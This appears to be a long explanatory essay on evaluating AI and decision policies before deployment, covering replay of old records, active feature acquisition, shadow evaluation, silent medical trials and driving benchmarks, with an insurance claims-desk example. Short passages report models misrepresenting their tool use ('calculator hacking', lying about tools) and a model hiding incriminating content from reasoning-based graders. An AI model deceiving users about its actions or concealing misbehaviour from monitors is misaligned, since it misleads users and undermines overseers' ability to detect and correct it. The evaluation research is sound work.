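The typical forecast was still fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast might have been 15 in 100,000 replies when the real rate was 10. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 in 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

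To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The method can't measure rare failures. OpenAI estimates that the lowest failure rate these experiments can measure is about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no failures. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a sample of a million.

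#### What the old model's earlier replies leave out

Each simulated reply follows a conversation that the old model helped to shape. Suppose the old model asks a customer for a receipt to support a claim, the customer replies angrily, and the candidate writes the next message. The simulation shows how the candidate handles an angry customer. The records don't include the conversation the candidate would have had from the start, in which it might have paid the claim at once and never caused the anger, or made a mistake in its first message that led to worse ones later.

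In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. This is reassuring about average rates in chat, but less so about failures that build up slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes mental health and self-harm tests in which a simulated user responds to each of the model's replies, because some problems emerge only over long exchanges.

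#### Simulating the tools

An unreleased model acting as an agent could do real damage if it repeated old tasks with live tools, so Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to agents, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate model. The simulator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only versions of network services.

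A GPT-5.4 judge then had to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. With all this help, the judge picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without it. Random guessing would give 50%. But a plausible tool response can still be wrong. For example, a simulated history tool at the claims desk might return one earlier claim when there were none, which would look normal and could change the decision.

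OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that outside customers use the model differently. The graders also relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

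#### Testing with public conversations

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the method picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at close to its real-world rate, although the behaviour was new with that model, so old conversations can expose new faults. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which give an agent few chances to misbehave in these ways.

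### Only the cases where two policies differ are informative

A large set of records can contain very little evidence about a change. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of cutting off network access for the program that grades coding agents' work. Cutting off the network stops agents from looking up solutions, but it could also make the grader reject correct work, because some graders download missing software packages while they run. The study reran 281 solutions that the original grader had accepted, and the offline grader rejected none.

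Only 59 of the 281 solutions, all in Go, tested the change. The other 222 were in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, for which the two graders had identical settings, so they would have passed however harmful the change was. With no failures in n independent cases, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is 4.95% for 59 cases, whereas counting all 281 would give 1.1% and overstate the evidence that the change is safe. Ruling out a failure rate of 3% would have taken 99 cases in which the settings differed.

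The 59 solutions came from only 25 programming tasks, and solutions to the same task tend to need the same packages, so 59 may overstate the number of independent observations. Counting tasks instead gives an upper limit of 11.29% on the share of tasks with a rejection. Another 13 Go solutions couldn't be tested properly, and they may include the ones most likely to fail.

Similarly, if the insurer's candidate and incumbent policies choose the same action on 9,000 of 10,000 claims, those 9,000 add nothing to the estimated difference between them. The desk should report the other 1,000 separately and assign its investigators to them. If the overall success rates were 98% and 97%, the one-point gap would be 100 claims, or ten percentage points on the 1,000 claims where the policies differ.

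### When the new policy changes which cases arrive

When cases share a queue, a policy's decision on one can affect others. If the candidate policy passes fewer claims to people, the claims it does pass wait less, and a claim-by-claim comparison misses this. Jarmak describes a replay with fixed arrivals, which runs the whole recorded stream of work through a new policy in its original order. The record must include each item's arrival time, priority and duration, the staff or machines that could have handled it, and the work already under way. Every policy then faces the same arrivals, so none performs better just because fewer items came in.

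Jarmak used records of eleven weeks of work by her own coding agents to compare scheduling policies. A rule with four inputs performed within 0.1% of sorting the work by priority. Nearly all the visible improvement was in one overloaded group of machines, because the order of a queue matters little when no work has to wait. Jarmak offers this as an illustration and doesn't expect the figures to carry over to other systems. She also recommends reporting delays for each class of work, since a policy can improve the average by making one class wait indefinitely.

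Fixing the arrivals makes the comparison fair, but it assumes the policy doesn't affect them. The claims in the insurer's records come from people who thought it worth claiming under the incumbent. Some customers may not have bothered with a £60 claim because the process was slow. If the candidate pays within a minute, more of them will claim, and so will people who have learned that nobody checks.

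Jarmak suggests testing the candidate on records from a later period that the developers haven't used, which can catch ordinary change over time. Such change can be large. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more within one model's release period than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the system prompt during those periods. But if the incumbent was still making decisions in the later period, those records can't show how people would respond to the candidate.

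Suppose last year's records contain 2,000 small phone claims, of which 60 were false. The candidate policy would have paid them all immediately, without checks, and the insurer decides it can afford 60 false claims to save the cost of 2,000 checks. People learn that these claims are no longer checked, and the next year brings 2,600 of them, 360 of them false. The insurer would then pay six times as many false claims as it had planned for, even if the estimate for the original 2,000 was exactly right.

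## What changes when the policy chooses what information to gather?

The insurer could count last year's false phone claims only because somebody had checked them. A policy that chooses what to check also determines which facts are recorded, so its records have blanks wherever a candidate would check something else. These blanks are worse than a missing outcome because they also leave us unable to tell what the candidate would have done next. Suppose the candidate would ask for a receipt for a £120 phone, then pay the claim or pass it to a person, depending on the receipt. If the incumbent never asked for one, the records can't show which the candidate would have done. Running the candidate alongside the incumbent on live claims doesn't help, since a candidate without authority can't ask the claimant anything.

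Replay lacks information only when the candidate would gather more than the incumbent did. The incumbent asks for receipts on claims from £200 to £2,000. If a candidate would ask for them only from £500, an engineer can take an old £300 claim, hide the stored receipt, let the candidate pay the claim, and then check the payment against the receipt. If a candidate would ask for them from £100, there are no stored receipts to show it for claims between £100 and £200.

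A fixed threshold is the hardest case because the hand-written rule never required receipts for small claims, whereas employees using their own judgement would have asked for a few over the years. The insurer could assume that £190 claims resemble £210 claims, but that is risky if claimants have learned where the threshold is.

### Buying the missing receipts

As with other missing support, the insurer can fill the gap by adding a little randomness. Suppose the desk receives 10,000 claims between £100 and £200 in a year, and its code picks 5% of them at random (these figures are illustrative). The 500 requests cost £2,500. If everybody replies and 20 receipts, or 4%, don't match the claim, the 95% margin of error is:

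1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) = 0.017

The true rate is therefore probably between 2.3% and 5.7%.

Whether this is precise enough depends on the decision. Suppose the average claim is £150 and the desk loses the full amount whenever it pays a claim that a receipt would have contradicted. A £5 request then pays for itself if more than 3.3% of receipts don't match. The range includes 3.3%, so 500 receipts aren't enough to tell whether the candidate's lower threshold would save money. Separating 4% from 3.3% would take about 3,300 receipts. But the choice matters little when the rate is this close to break-even, since at 4% each request saves only £1 on average. If the rate had been 1% or 10%, 500 receipts would have been enough.

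The code has to select the claims. If employees pick the ones that look suspicious, they will find a higher rate of mismatches than there is among all claims. Missing replies cause a similar problem. If 50 of the 500 claimants never answer and 18 of the other 450 receipts don't match, the mismatch rate among the replies is still 4%, but the rate for all 500 could be between 3.6% and 13.6%.

### Estimating what a search policy would cost

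Researchers call this active feature acquisition. A feature is one fact about a case, and the policy decides case by case which features are worth their cost. The idea has many names, including "value of information" in economics and "dynamic testing regimes" in medical statistics. *AFABench* (2025) reports that a lack of standard benchmarks had made it hard to compare methods for training such policies.

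Von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*, address a different problem, which is how to estimate the performance of any such policy from old records. They use the example of a patient with chest pain. The doctor orders a blood test for $100, reads the result, and then decides whether to order an invasive scan of the heart's arteries before making a diagnosis. For a new testing policy, they want to know two averages, which add up to its total cost per case:

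J = E[cost of the information gathered] + E[cost of wrong decisions]

If a candidate policy at the claims desk requests a receipt on 30% of claims, each request costs £5, and wrong decisions cost an average of £4 per claim, then J is (0.30 × £5) + £4 = £5.50 per claim.

To estimate J from old records, the researchers rely mainly on three assumptions:

- **No direct effect.** Gathering the information doesn't change the case. A blood test hardly affects a patient, but the invasive scan can cause bleeding. A request for a receipt might lead a dishonest claimant to withdraw, or an honest one to give up.
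- **Missing at random.** Facts that are in every record explain why the old policy gathered information in some cases and not in others. An employee breaks this assumption by asking for a receipt because the claimant sounded nervous, without noting it down.
- **Positivity.** This is the support condition again, applied to information: for each kind of case, the old policy sometimes gathered at least the information that the candidate would gather.

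Von Kleist and colleagues show that old records can't, in general, determine J when the first two assumptions both fail. If requesting information changes the case but the records explain every request, the reweighting methods for ordinary actions still apply, but those methods need records in which the old policy made the same requests as the candidate policy.

The hand-written incumbent policy fully satisfies the second assumption because only the amount determines whether it asks. For the same reason, it violates the third assumption for claims below £200. Experienced employees would probably satisfy the third but violate the second, because they would ask about claims of every size for reasons that nobody wrote down.

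#### Weighting the simulated searches

The words "at least" in the third assumption make many more records usable. Suppose there are four possible tests and the candidate uses only the first two. A method that fills in all the missing test results needs patients who had all four. The companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues, 2023), shows that patients who had at least the first two are enough.

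The method runs the candidate on each old record and blocks any request for information that the record lacks. Blocking distorts the results, so each simulated run gets a weight, as in inverse propensity scoring. For a single step, the weight is:

w = (candidate's probability of the step ÷ simulation's probability of the step) ÷ P(record contains at least the information used)

For longer searches, the first ratio becomes a product over all the steps. Suppose the old policy asked for receipts on a random 20% of 1,000 similar claims, and the candidate policy would ask with probability 0.5.

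| Record | Simulated step | Runs | Weight | Claims represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a receipt | Ask | 100 | (0.5 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 500 |
| Has a receipt | Don't ask | 100 | (0.5 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1 = 1 | 100 |
| No receipt | Don't ask, because asking is blocked | 800 | (0.5 ÷ 1) ÷ 1 = 0.5 | 400 |

The weighted runs represent 500 claims with a request and 500 without, the same split the candidate would produce. Without the weights, the simulation would contain only 100 requests, and the estimated cost of receipts would be £500 instead of £2,500.

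Some earlier work on active feature acquisition blocked requests in this way but left out the correction. Two other shortcuts are also biased. One fills each blank with an average value. At the claims desk, filling in every missing receipt with the usual result, "matches", would make receipts look useless, because they would never change a decision. The other uses only the records in which the old policy collected everything, and those cases may be unusual. In simulations with up to 40,000 records, von Kleist and colleagues found that all three shortcuts settled on wrong answers, while the weighted estimate approached the right one. When the candidate policy requested each costly feature 10% of the time, the weighted estimate got there much faster than a method restricted to complete records. At 90%, this advantage almost disappeared.

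The method also assumes that every old record contains the right answer, as a hospital's records might contain the final diagnosis. An insurer may not have those answers. To use the 800 records without receipts, the desk would first have to find out which of those claims were valid.

### Why rarely collected information looks less useful

Even when positivity holds, information that the old policy seldom gathered tends to look less valuable than it is. Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, illustrate this with Alzheimer's disease. Because sampling spinal fluid is invasive, doctors do it mainly for high-risk patients, which leaves a model few samples to learn from.

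A common way to value a test is to measure how much it reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. After a spinal fluid result, a model's prediction may be uncertain because the result doesn't settle the diagnosis, or because the model was trained on few similar results. More training data would remove the second kind of uncertainty. An evaluation that counts both kinds therefore rates the test too low when such data is scarce.

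For example, suppose the desk has seen only three handwritten receipts, and all three claims were valid. A model that began by treating every rate of valid claims as equally likely would give the next such claim an 80% chance of being valid. The uncertainty of an 80% prediction is 0.72 bits, on a scale where a coin toss has 1 bit. We can also compute the uncertainty for each possible rate and average the results, giving more weight to rates that fit the three claims better. That average is 0.60 bits. The other 0.12 bits come from having only three examples. Kobayashi and colleagues' correction amounts to using 0.60 instead of 0.72.

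The correction reduced the bias in Kobayashi and colleagues' simulations, where they could calculate the true values. It helped much less with choosing a policy, since the share of policy pairs that the estimates ranked correctly rose by about 2 percentage points at best and hardly changed in many settings. The rankings didn't improve significantly on intensive-care records used to predict sepsis or on a set of public datasets. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the corrections for sepsis weren't precise enough to overcome the gaps between policies. An insurer that suspects it is undervaluing a rare kind of check would probably learn more by paying for another hundred of those checks than by applying the correction.

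### When more of the same data can't help

Even unlimited data collected under one measurement scheme may not determine how well a different set of measurements would have predicted a given quantity. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (Zhang, 2026) proves this for a setting where the old scheme takes certain measurements of each case and also records that quantity.

The simplest example has four equally spaced readings, such as four readings from a patient during one day. The aim is to predict their average. The old scheme records the first reading and the true average for every patient, and the alternative would use the second and third readings. Each reading has a variance of 1, and the correlation between two readings depends only on how far apart they are. Here are two worlds that fit the same data:

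| Quantity | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation one step apart | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Correlation two steps apart | −0.13 | 0.40 |
| Correlation three steps apart | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| Covariance of the first reading with the average | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| Variance of the average | 0.428 | 0.428 |
| Share of variance explained by the first reading | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Share explained by the second and third readings | 0.68 | 0.83 |

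The old scheme reveals only the covariance and the variance in the middle of the table. These give two equations for three unknown correlations, so many combinations fit. The second and third readings, which are one step apart, overlap more in World A than in World B, so the pair adds less information in World A. Data from a million more patients under the old scheme would make the estimates of 0.388 and 0.428 more precise but still not show whether the alternative is worth 0.68 or 0.83.

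#### Two ways to get the missing evidence

One remedy is to add the specific measurements that distinguish between the possible worlds. In this example, also taking the second reading on the same patients is enough, because correlations are assumed to depend only on the gap between readings. If they could also depend on the time of day, the study would need both the second and third readings. At the claims desk, the 500 random receipts are a targeted measurement of this kind. They can be used to estimate the value of a £100 threshold, but not the benefit of, say, phoning the shop.

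The other remedy is to measure a small random sample of cases as completely as possible. This takes more work per case, but the same sample can be used to compare many alternatives, including ones nobody has proposed yet. For example, the desk could collect the receipt, photographs and the shop's confirmation for 200 random claims of all sizes.

Zhang tested alternative observation schedules on 84 long heart-rhythm recordings, with a median length of 24 hours, that experts had labelled in full. The task was to predict the share of time a patient spent in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Predictions explained 70% of the variation between patients when about an hour of observation came from one central block, and 97% when the same amount was spread over four separate windows.

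A small sample is less reliable for choosing between similar options. In a similar analysis of sleep recordings, Zhang let an algorithm choose the best 16 moments for predicting the share of dream sleep. Predictions from these moments explained 69% of the variation, compared with 74% for 16 evenly spaced moments. The desk's 200 claims might show that receipts are worth more than photographs for phones, but they are too few to choose between thresholds of £140 and £150.

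### When a replay reveals too much

A replay can also make a candidate look too good by giving it information it hasn't requested yet. Suppose the desk replays 10,000 old claims that all have stored receipts, and 400 of the receipts don't match their claims. If the engineer gives the candidate each complete record, it can request receipts for only those 400 claims. It then appears to catch every mismatch for £2,000, when requesting a receipt from every claimant would cost £50,000. It couldn't do this on live claims, because nobody knows which receipts won't match until they arrive.

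*Acquisition Conditioned Oracle for Nongreedy Active Feature Acquisition* (Valancius, Lennon and Oliva, 2023) describes the same mistake in earlier research. Some methods trained a policy to imitate a "cheating oracle", which chose the next feature by trying out all the uncollected values and comparing each prediction with the true answer. The paper's alternative looks up similar past cases and averages over their values, so it uses only what the policy could know at that moment.

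Leaks can be less obvious than a visible receipt or the "receipt requested" column mentioned earlier. The number of days a claim stayed open or the number of documents on file would also reveal which claims had involved a request.

#### Testing for information the policy shouldn't have

*CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an audit for language-model cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and the system pays for a checker or a larger model only if the answer looks doubtful. To compare cascades fairly, researchers often generate and store all the models' answers in advance. The code that decides whether to pay for the larger model could then read that model's stored answer without paying for it.

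The audit first requires the system to reveal a stored answer only after a successful, paid call. A ledger records each call, its cost and the remaining budget. Faulty code might still read a stored answer without making a ledger entry, so the audit also tests behaviour directly. It replays a decision twice with the same visible information and random draws, changing only something that should still be hidden between replays. If the decision changes, hidden information has influenced it.

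The desk could run this test on a £640 laptop claim before anyone has asked for a receipt. It would make two copies of the claim, one with a hidden receipt for £640 and the other with a hidden receipt for £64. The candidate should make the same first choice for both copies, but its choices may differ after it has requested the receipt.

| What the auditor checks | Faults visible in the log that it caught | Unlogged reads that it caught |
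|---|---|---|
| Final answer, number of calls and total cost | 0% | 0% |
| The full ledger | 99.83% | 0% |
| The full ledger and the paired replay | 99.83% | 99.82% |

None of these checks raised a false alarm on clean runs. Hu and colleagues also found that correcting the records changed the conclusion about the policies' quality and cost in 784 of 2,304 corrupted comparisons (34%).

Hu and colleagues inserted these faults themselves, so the detection rates may not apply to mistakes real developers make. The test can also miss leaks that nobody thought to look for. Changing one hidden item at a time caught none of the faults that depended on two hidden items together, while changing both at once caught 99.3% of them. The audit also assumes that the software writes the ledger accurately.

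### What the decision record must add

The decision record for claim 48213, the £640 laptop, already contains the context, the available actions and the probability of asking for a receipt. A fair replay of the search requires more detail about the information. The values are again illustrative.

| Field to add | Stored value | Why it matters later |
|---|---|---|
| Sources available | Insurance terms, claims history and receipt; all working | Skipping a source by choice looks the same as skipping one that was out of service |
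| Requests, with times | Terms at 10:42:01, history at 10:42:03, receipt at 10:42:07 | The replay must hide each result until the candidate requests it |
| Results, with arrival times | Receipt for £640 on 16 November | A fact that arrived on 16 November can't explain a decision made on 12 November |
| Cost | £5 and a four-day wait | The estimate of J needs it |
| Remaining limit | One more request allowed | A policy may stop because it has used up its limit |
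| Reason for stopping | The receipt matched the claim | The desk might also stop because nobody replied, a source failed or time ran out |

The reason for stopping is easy to leave out because it seems obvious from the final action. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a small model answered a question, the checker rejected the answer, and the larger model was unavailable, so the system returned the small model's answer. It would have returned the same answer if it had relied on the small model from the start. At the claims desk, a payment without a receipt might mean that the candidate classed the claim as safe, or that the email system was down. An engineer who confused the two would misjudge how often the candidate chooses to ask.

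These records can also reveal searches that never affect a decision. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, a small model answered 128 maths questions, 89 of them with low confidence. One cascade sent those 89 questions straight to a larger model. Another ran a checker on the answers first, but the checker rejected all 89, so the questions went to the larger model anyway. Both cascades matched the stored answer on 41 questions, but the one with the checker cost 11% more.

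The insurer can look for the same waste in its £5 receipts by counting, for each type of item, how many receipts changed a decision. Where almost none did, it can stop asking for them routinely, but it should still ask in a few randomly chosen cases. Otherwise its records will have a new gap, and it won't notice if false claims for those items start to rise.

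## What does shadow evaluation show, and what does it miss?

When the desk replays an old claim, it has to hide the receipt until the candidate asks for it. Shadow evaluation avoids this problem, because the candidate chooses while the claim is still open and no receipt has arrived. It can also reveal faults that old records can't, such as a data feed that fails on a busy morning. At the claims desk, it works in four steps:

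1. When a claim arrives, the software sends one copy to the incumbent and one to the candidate.
2. The incumbent decides, and its choice takes effect as usual.
3. The candidate decides too. The software stores its choice and the time it took, and blocks any payment, refusal or email.
4. Employees compare the two choices, and later compare the candidate's choice with what happened to the claim.

The candidate should run as soon as the claim arrives. If the desk runs it overnight to save money, the desk learns nothing about delays, and the candidate's inputs may include corrections that employees made during the day.

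Suppose the desk does this for four weeks and 4,000 claims (the figures are illustrative).

| Incumbent's action | Candidate would pay | Candidate would ask for a receipt | Candidate would pass it on | Candidate would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid at once | 2,100 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Asked for a receipt | 660 | 430 | 250 | 60 |
| Passed it to a person | 40 | 20 | 130 | 10 |

The policies agree on 2,660 claims, about two-thirds. The insurer wants the candidate to behave differently, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. The most informative claims are the 660 that the candidate would have paid at once but for which the incumbent asked for a receipt, because the receipts show how many of those payments would have been wrong. The incumbent also asked for receipts on 60 claims that the candidate would have refused. If 45 of those claimants send a matching receipt, the insurer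 has found a serious fault in the candidate without refusing any of them.

The table also helps with staffing, because it shows that the candidate would have sent 480 claims to people, while the incumbent sent 200 plus those whose receipts didn't match.

### Previewing an action or carrying it out somewhere safe

Blocking every action leaves the code that carries out actions untested. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated workflows that edit software projects, therefore separates two kinds of test. In "staged" mode, the workflow lists the changes it would make and a person judges them. GitHub uses "shadow evaluation" more narrowly than usual, to mean a test in which the workflow makes its changes to a stand-in project that nobody depends on. GitHub recommends staged mode when the main doubt is whether the workflow chooses the right changes, and the stand-in project when the doubt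 is about how it makes them, such as whether it has the right permissions or makes the same change twice.

Suppose the candidate policy decides to pay £150, the bank is slow to reply, and the code sends the payment again. A preview shows only one sensible decision, but a run against a test bank account shows that the money was paid twice.

GitHub also advises teams to record whether a person or a program made each later correction. At the claims desk, a program might mark any claim as valid if 90 days pass without a complaint. If the desk treated those marks as human verdicts, almost every payment would look correct.

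### Silent trials in medicine

Doctors call a shadow evaluation a silent trial. The software makes predictions about current patients, but the staff treating them don't see the predictions.

Such a trial can expose a fault that testing on old data missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which children will need surgery. On images held back from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90, meaning that it ranked a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't 90% of the time. The team then ran it silently on 523 kidneys between August and December 2020. Its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney.

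The new patients were younger, and more of them had the obstruction on the right. The team first gave the model each child's age and which side the kidney was on, but the score rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85. After retraining on both sets of patients, the model scored 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys.

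A smaller fall is easier to overlook. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) tested a model at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. It uses a heart patient's first-day records to predict whether the stay will be short (one to three days) or longer. They built and tested it with patients admitted between June 2021 and June 2023, then ran it silently on 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024.

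| Measure | Test on earlier patients | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions that were correct | 88% | 78% |
| Short stays identified | 79% | 70% |
| Long stays identified | 91% | 82% |

The error rate nearly doubled, from 12% in the earlier test to 22% in the silent one, though Rigny and colleagues describe the two results as consistent. A change in the mix of short and long stays can't explain much of this, because the model got worse at both. The paper discusses why short stays are harder to predict than long ones, but they were already harder to predict in the first test. A hospital that planned its beds around 88% accuracy would have received many more wrong predictions than it expected.

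Language-model agents can lose accuracy in the same way. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that looks for side effects of cancer treatment in doctors' notes. The system ran silently for three months on 884 notes and did worse than it had on older notes. The paper attributes the drop to changes in how doctors wrote and in the mix of cases.

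#### Failed requests and too many alerts

Silent trials also test the equipment around a model and show how much work the model would create. *P-WIN deployment* describes a 90-day trial in a children's intensive care unit, where the model's requests for patient data sometimes failed. About 24 of every 25 alerts were false alarms, which staff would have had to check. The team didn't measure how much load the model put on the hospital's server. That's worth checking in any shadow run, because a candidate whose decisions aren't used can still slow down the system that makes the real ones.

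A team can use the expected workload to choose a setting. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes running software in shadow at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The software recognises 124 kinds of finding, and the trusts had to decide which ones should move an X-ray up the queue.

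| Findings that trigger priority | Share of 13,802 new X-rays moved up | Share of 1,282 known cancers moved up |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 11% | 91% |
| 32 | 22% | 96% |
| 41 | 38% | 97% |

The clinicians chose the 32 findings. Using 41 would have caught 18 more of the known cancers but moved up about 2,200 more of the new X-rays.

The shadow run supplied only the middle column. Two months was too short to learn which of the new patients had cancer, so Bramley and colleagues took the cancer cases from older records. They included only patients whose original X-ray report had noted an abnormality, so the 96% doesn't show how well the software finds cancers that radiologists miss.

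#### What the trials measured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) searched for trials from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 of the 891 articles it found. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as AUROC. Far fewer compared the model's output with what clinicians established about the same patients, and those comparisons varied widely in thoroughness. The articles also focused less on the people who would use the software.

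This is a serious weakness because a nurse can't tell from a good AUROC how many alerts to expect. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, similarly complains in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials relied on measures that weren't clinically useful. There are still no formal guidelines for running a silent trial.

An international group called CANAIRI is writing some. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, set out the group's argument that hospitals lack evidence of how a tool performs on their own patients and systems. A silent trial can supply this evidence before the tool affects anyone's care. It also lets the hospital check data security, choose risk thresholds and see whether the tool works equally well for different groups of local patients. Melissa McCradden,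 who leads the group, wants silent trials to become mandatory. The Toronto kidney trial supports the argument for local testing, since file formats could easily differ between two hospitals. McCradden and colleagues also expect silent trials to test how a tool fits into daily work, but a trial can test this only partly when staff never see the tool's output.

### Trying out a spending limit

Hand-written rules benefit from shadow running too, because it's hard to guess how many people a new limit will affect. PayPal's gateway for language models lets administrators set budgets for its more than 12,000 developers. According to Sasidharan and colleagues, the gateway always counts spending, but a separate switch controls whether it enforces the budgets. New budgets start in shadow, where the gateway calculates how close each person is to the limit but blocks nobody. If the calculation fails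 in shadow, the gateway logs the error and lets the request through. Once the budget is enforced, the same failure blocks the request, so a faulty rule enforced without a shadow period could cut off the whole company.

Another reason for PayPal's caution is that a new monthly budget counts what people have spent since the start of the month. If an administrator enforced a new $500 limit on the 20th, everyone who had already spent $500 would lose access immediately.

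PayPal's developers can see how close they are to a limit that isn't in force yet, so some may cut back early and make the limit look less disruptive than it will be. The log can also make the limit look more disruptive than it will be. A developer who passes the limit during shadow evaluation may send hundreds more requests that it would have blocked, whereas under a real limit the same developer might switch to a cheaper model after the first refusal. Counting the people affected is therefore more informative than counting requests.

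### What the candidate can't find out without authority

Like old records, a shadow run can't show how people would have responded to the candidate. The desk can have employees investigate the 50 paid claims that the candidate would have refused, but it won't see how those claimants would have reacted to a refusal, or what people would have sent in response to the candidate's 150 extra receipt requests.

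People's reactions can change how well a policy works. Many hospitals let staff mute sepsis alerts temporarily to limit interruptions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated this muting and found that one model's AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis often triggered false alarms early on, and muting those alarms also silenced the later alerts that mattered. A silent trial misses this effect because nobody mutes alerts during it. A team could simulate such reactions on stored predictions, but only the ones it thinks of in advance.

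Acting on predictions can even make a useful model look inaccurate. If nurses respond to a warning and prevent the emergency, the record shows a warning but no emergency, which looks like a false alarm. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) describe this effect in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of 18 studies, but caution that there is little direct evidence from live use. If measured accuracy falls after a silent trial, the model may be failing, or people may be using it well.

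### Recorded drives and interactive driving

Research on self-driving cars gives a clearer measure of what a test can miss when the policy has no control, because researchers can test the same model with and without control of the car. In a recorded-drive test, the model sees images from a human's drive and proposes a path, but the car follows the human's route regardless. The model has no influence on the drive, like a candidate policy in shadow evaluation. In an interactive simulator, the model's steering moves the car and so changes the next image it sees.

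In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues found that two models with identical errors on recorded drives could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Average error doesn't distinguish small random steering errors, which make a car wobble, from a small constant pull to one side, which eventually causes a crash.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) even reports a negative relationship between the two kinds of score. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the score on recorded driving measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path.

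| Planner | Recorded score | Interactive score |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, a simple rule more than twenty years old | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a small network that predicts the human's path | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 possible paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, which is PDM-Closed with a learned correction to the later part of the path | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Hybrid's correction doubled the score against recorded driving but did not improve the driving in simulation, because the simulator steers by only the first two seconds of each proposed path and the correction changes only what comes after that.

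Recorded tests have improved since then. NAVSIM, now the main one, checks whether a proposed path causes a collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with scores from an interactive test, Bench2Drive. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The older measure, distance from the human's path, had no significant correlation with the interactive scores. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only eight methods. One of them, SafeDrive, came third in the recorded test and fifth in the interactive one, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalises driving too slowly. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, points out that replay fixes the car's progress along the route, so it can't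 show how much progress a planner gives up for safety.

A policy can score well on recorded data and still fail at a basic task when it is in control. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. On recorded frames, the four models with a NAVSIM score planned 86% to 95% of turns successfully. In three interactive simulators, the six models completed 36% of turns on average, even though the rules for passing were more lenient. The best result for any model in any simulator was 68%, while the recorded human drivers passed 88% to 100%.

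To find the cause, Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4° as it entered junctions that a model normally handled. This made each model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns. For turns that models had already failed, they corrected each planned path by the car's heading error, typically less than 2°. The car then completed 36 of 71 turns, compared with three when the path was rotated by the same angle in a random direction. The models could plan a turn from where a human driver would be, but often couldn't recover from their own small errors, which a recorded drive never requires them to do.

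This problem is probably smaller for the claims desk when it makes one decision and closes the case. An agent that exchanges ten emails with a claimant is more like the car, because a misunderstanding in its first message affects every reply it receives.

### How much simulators and small live trials can add

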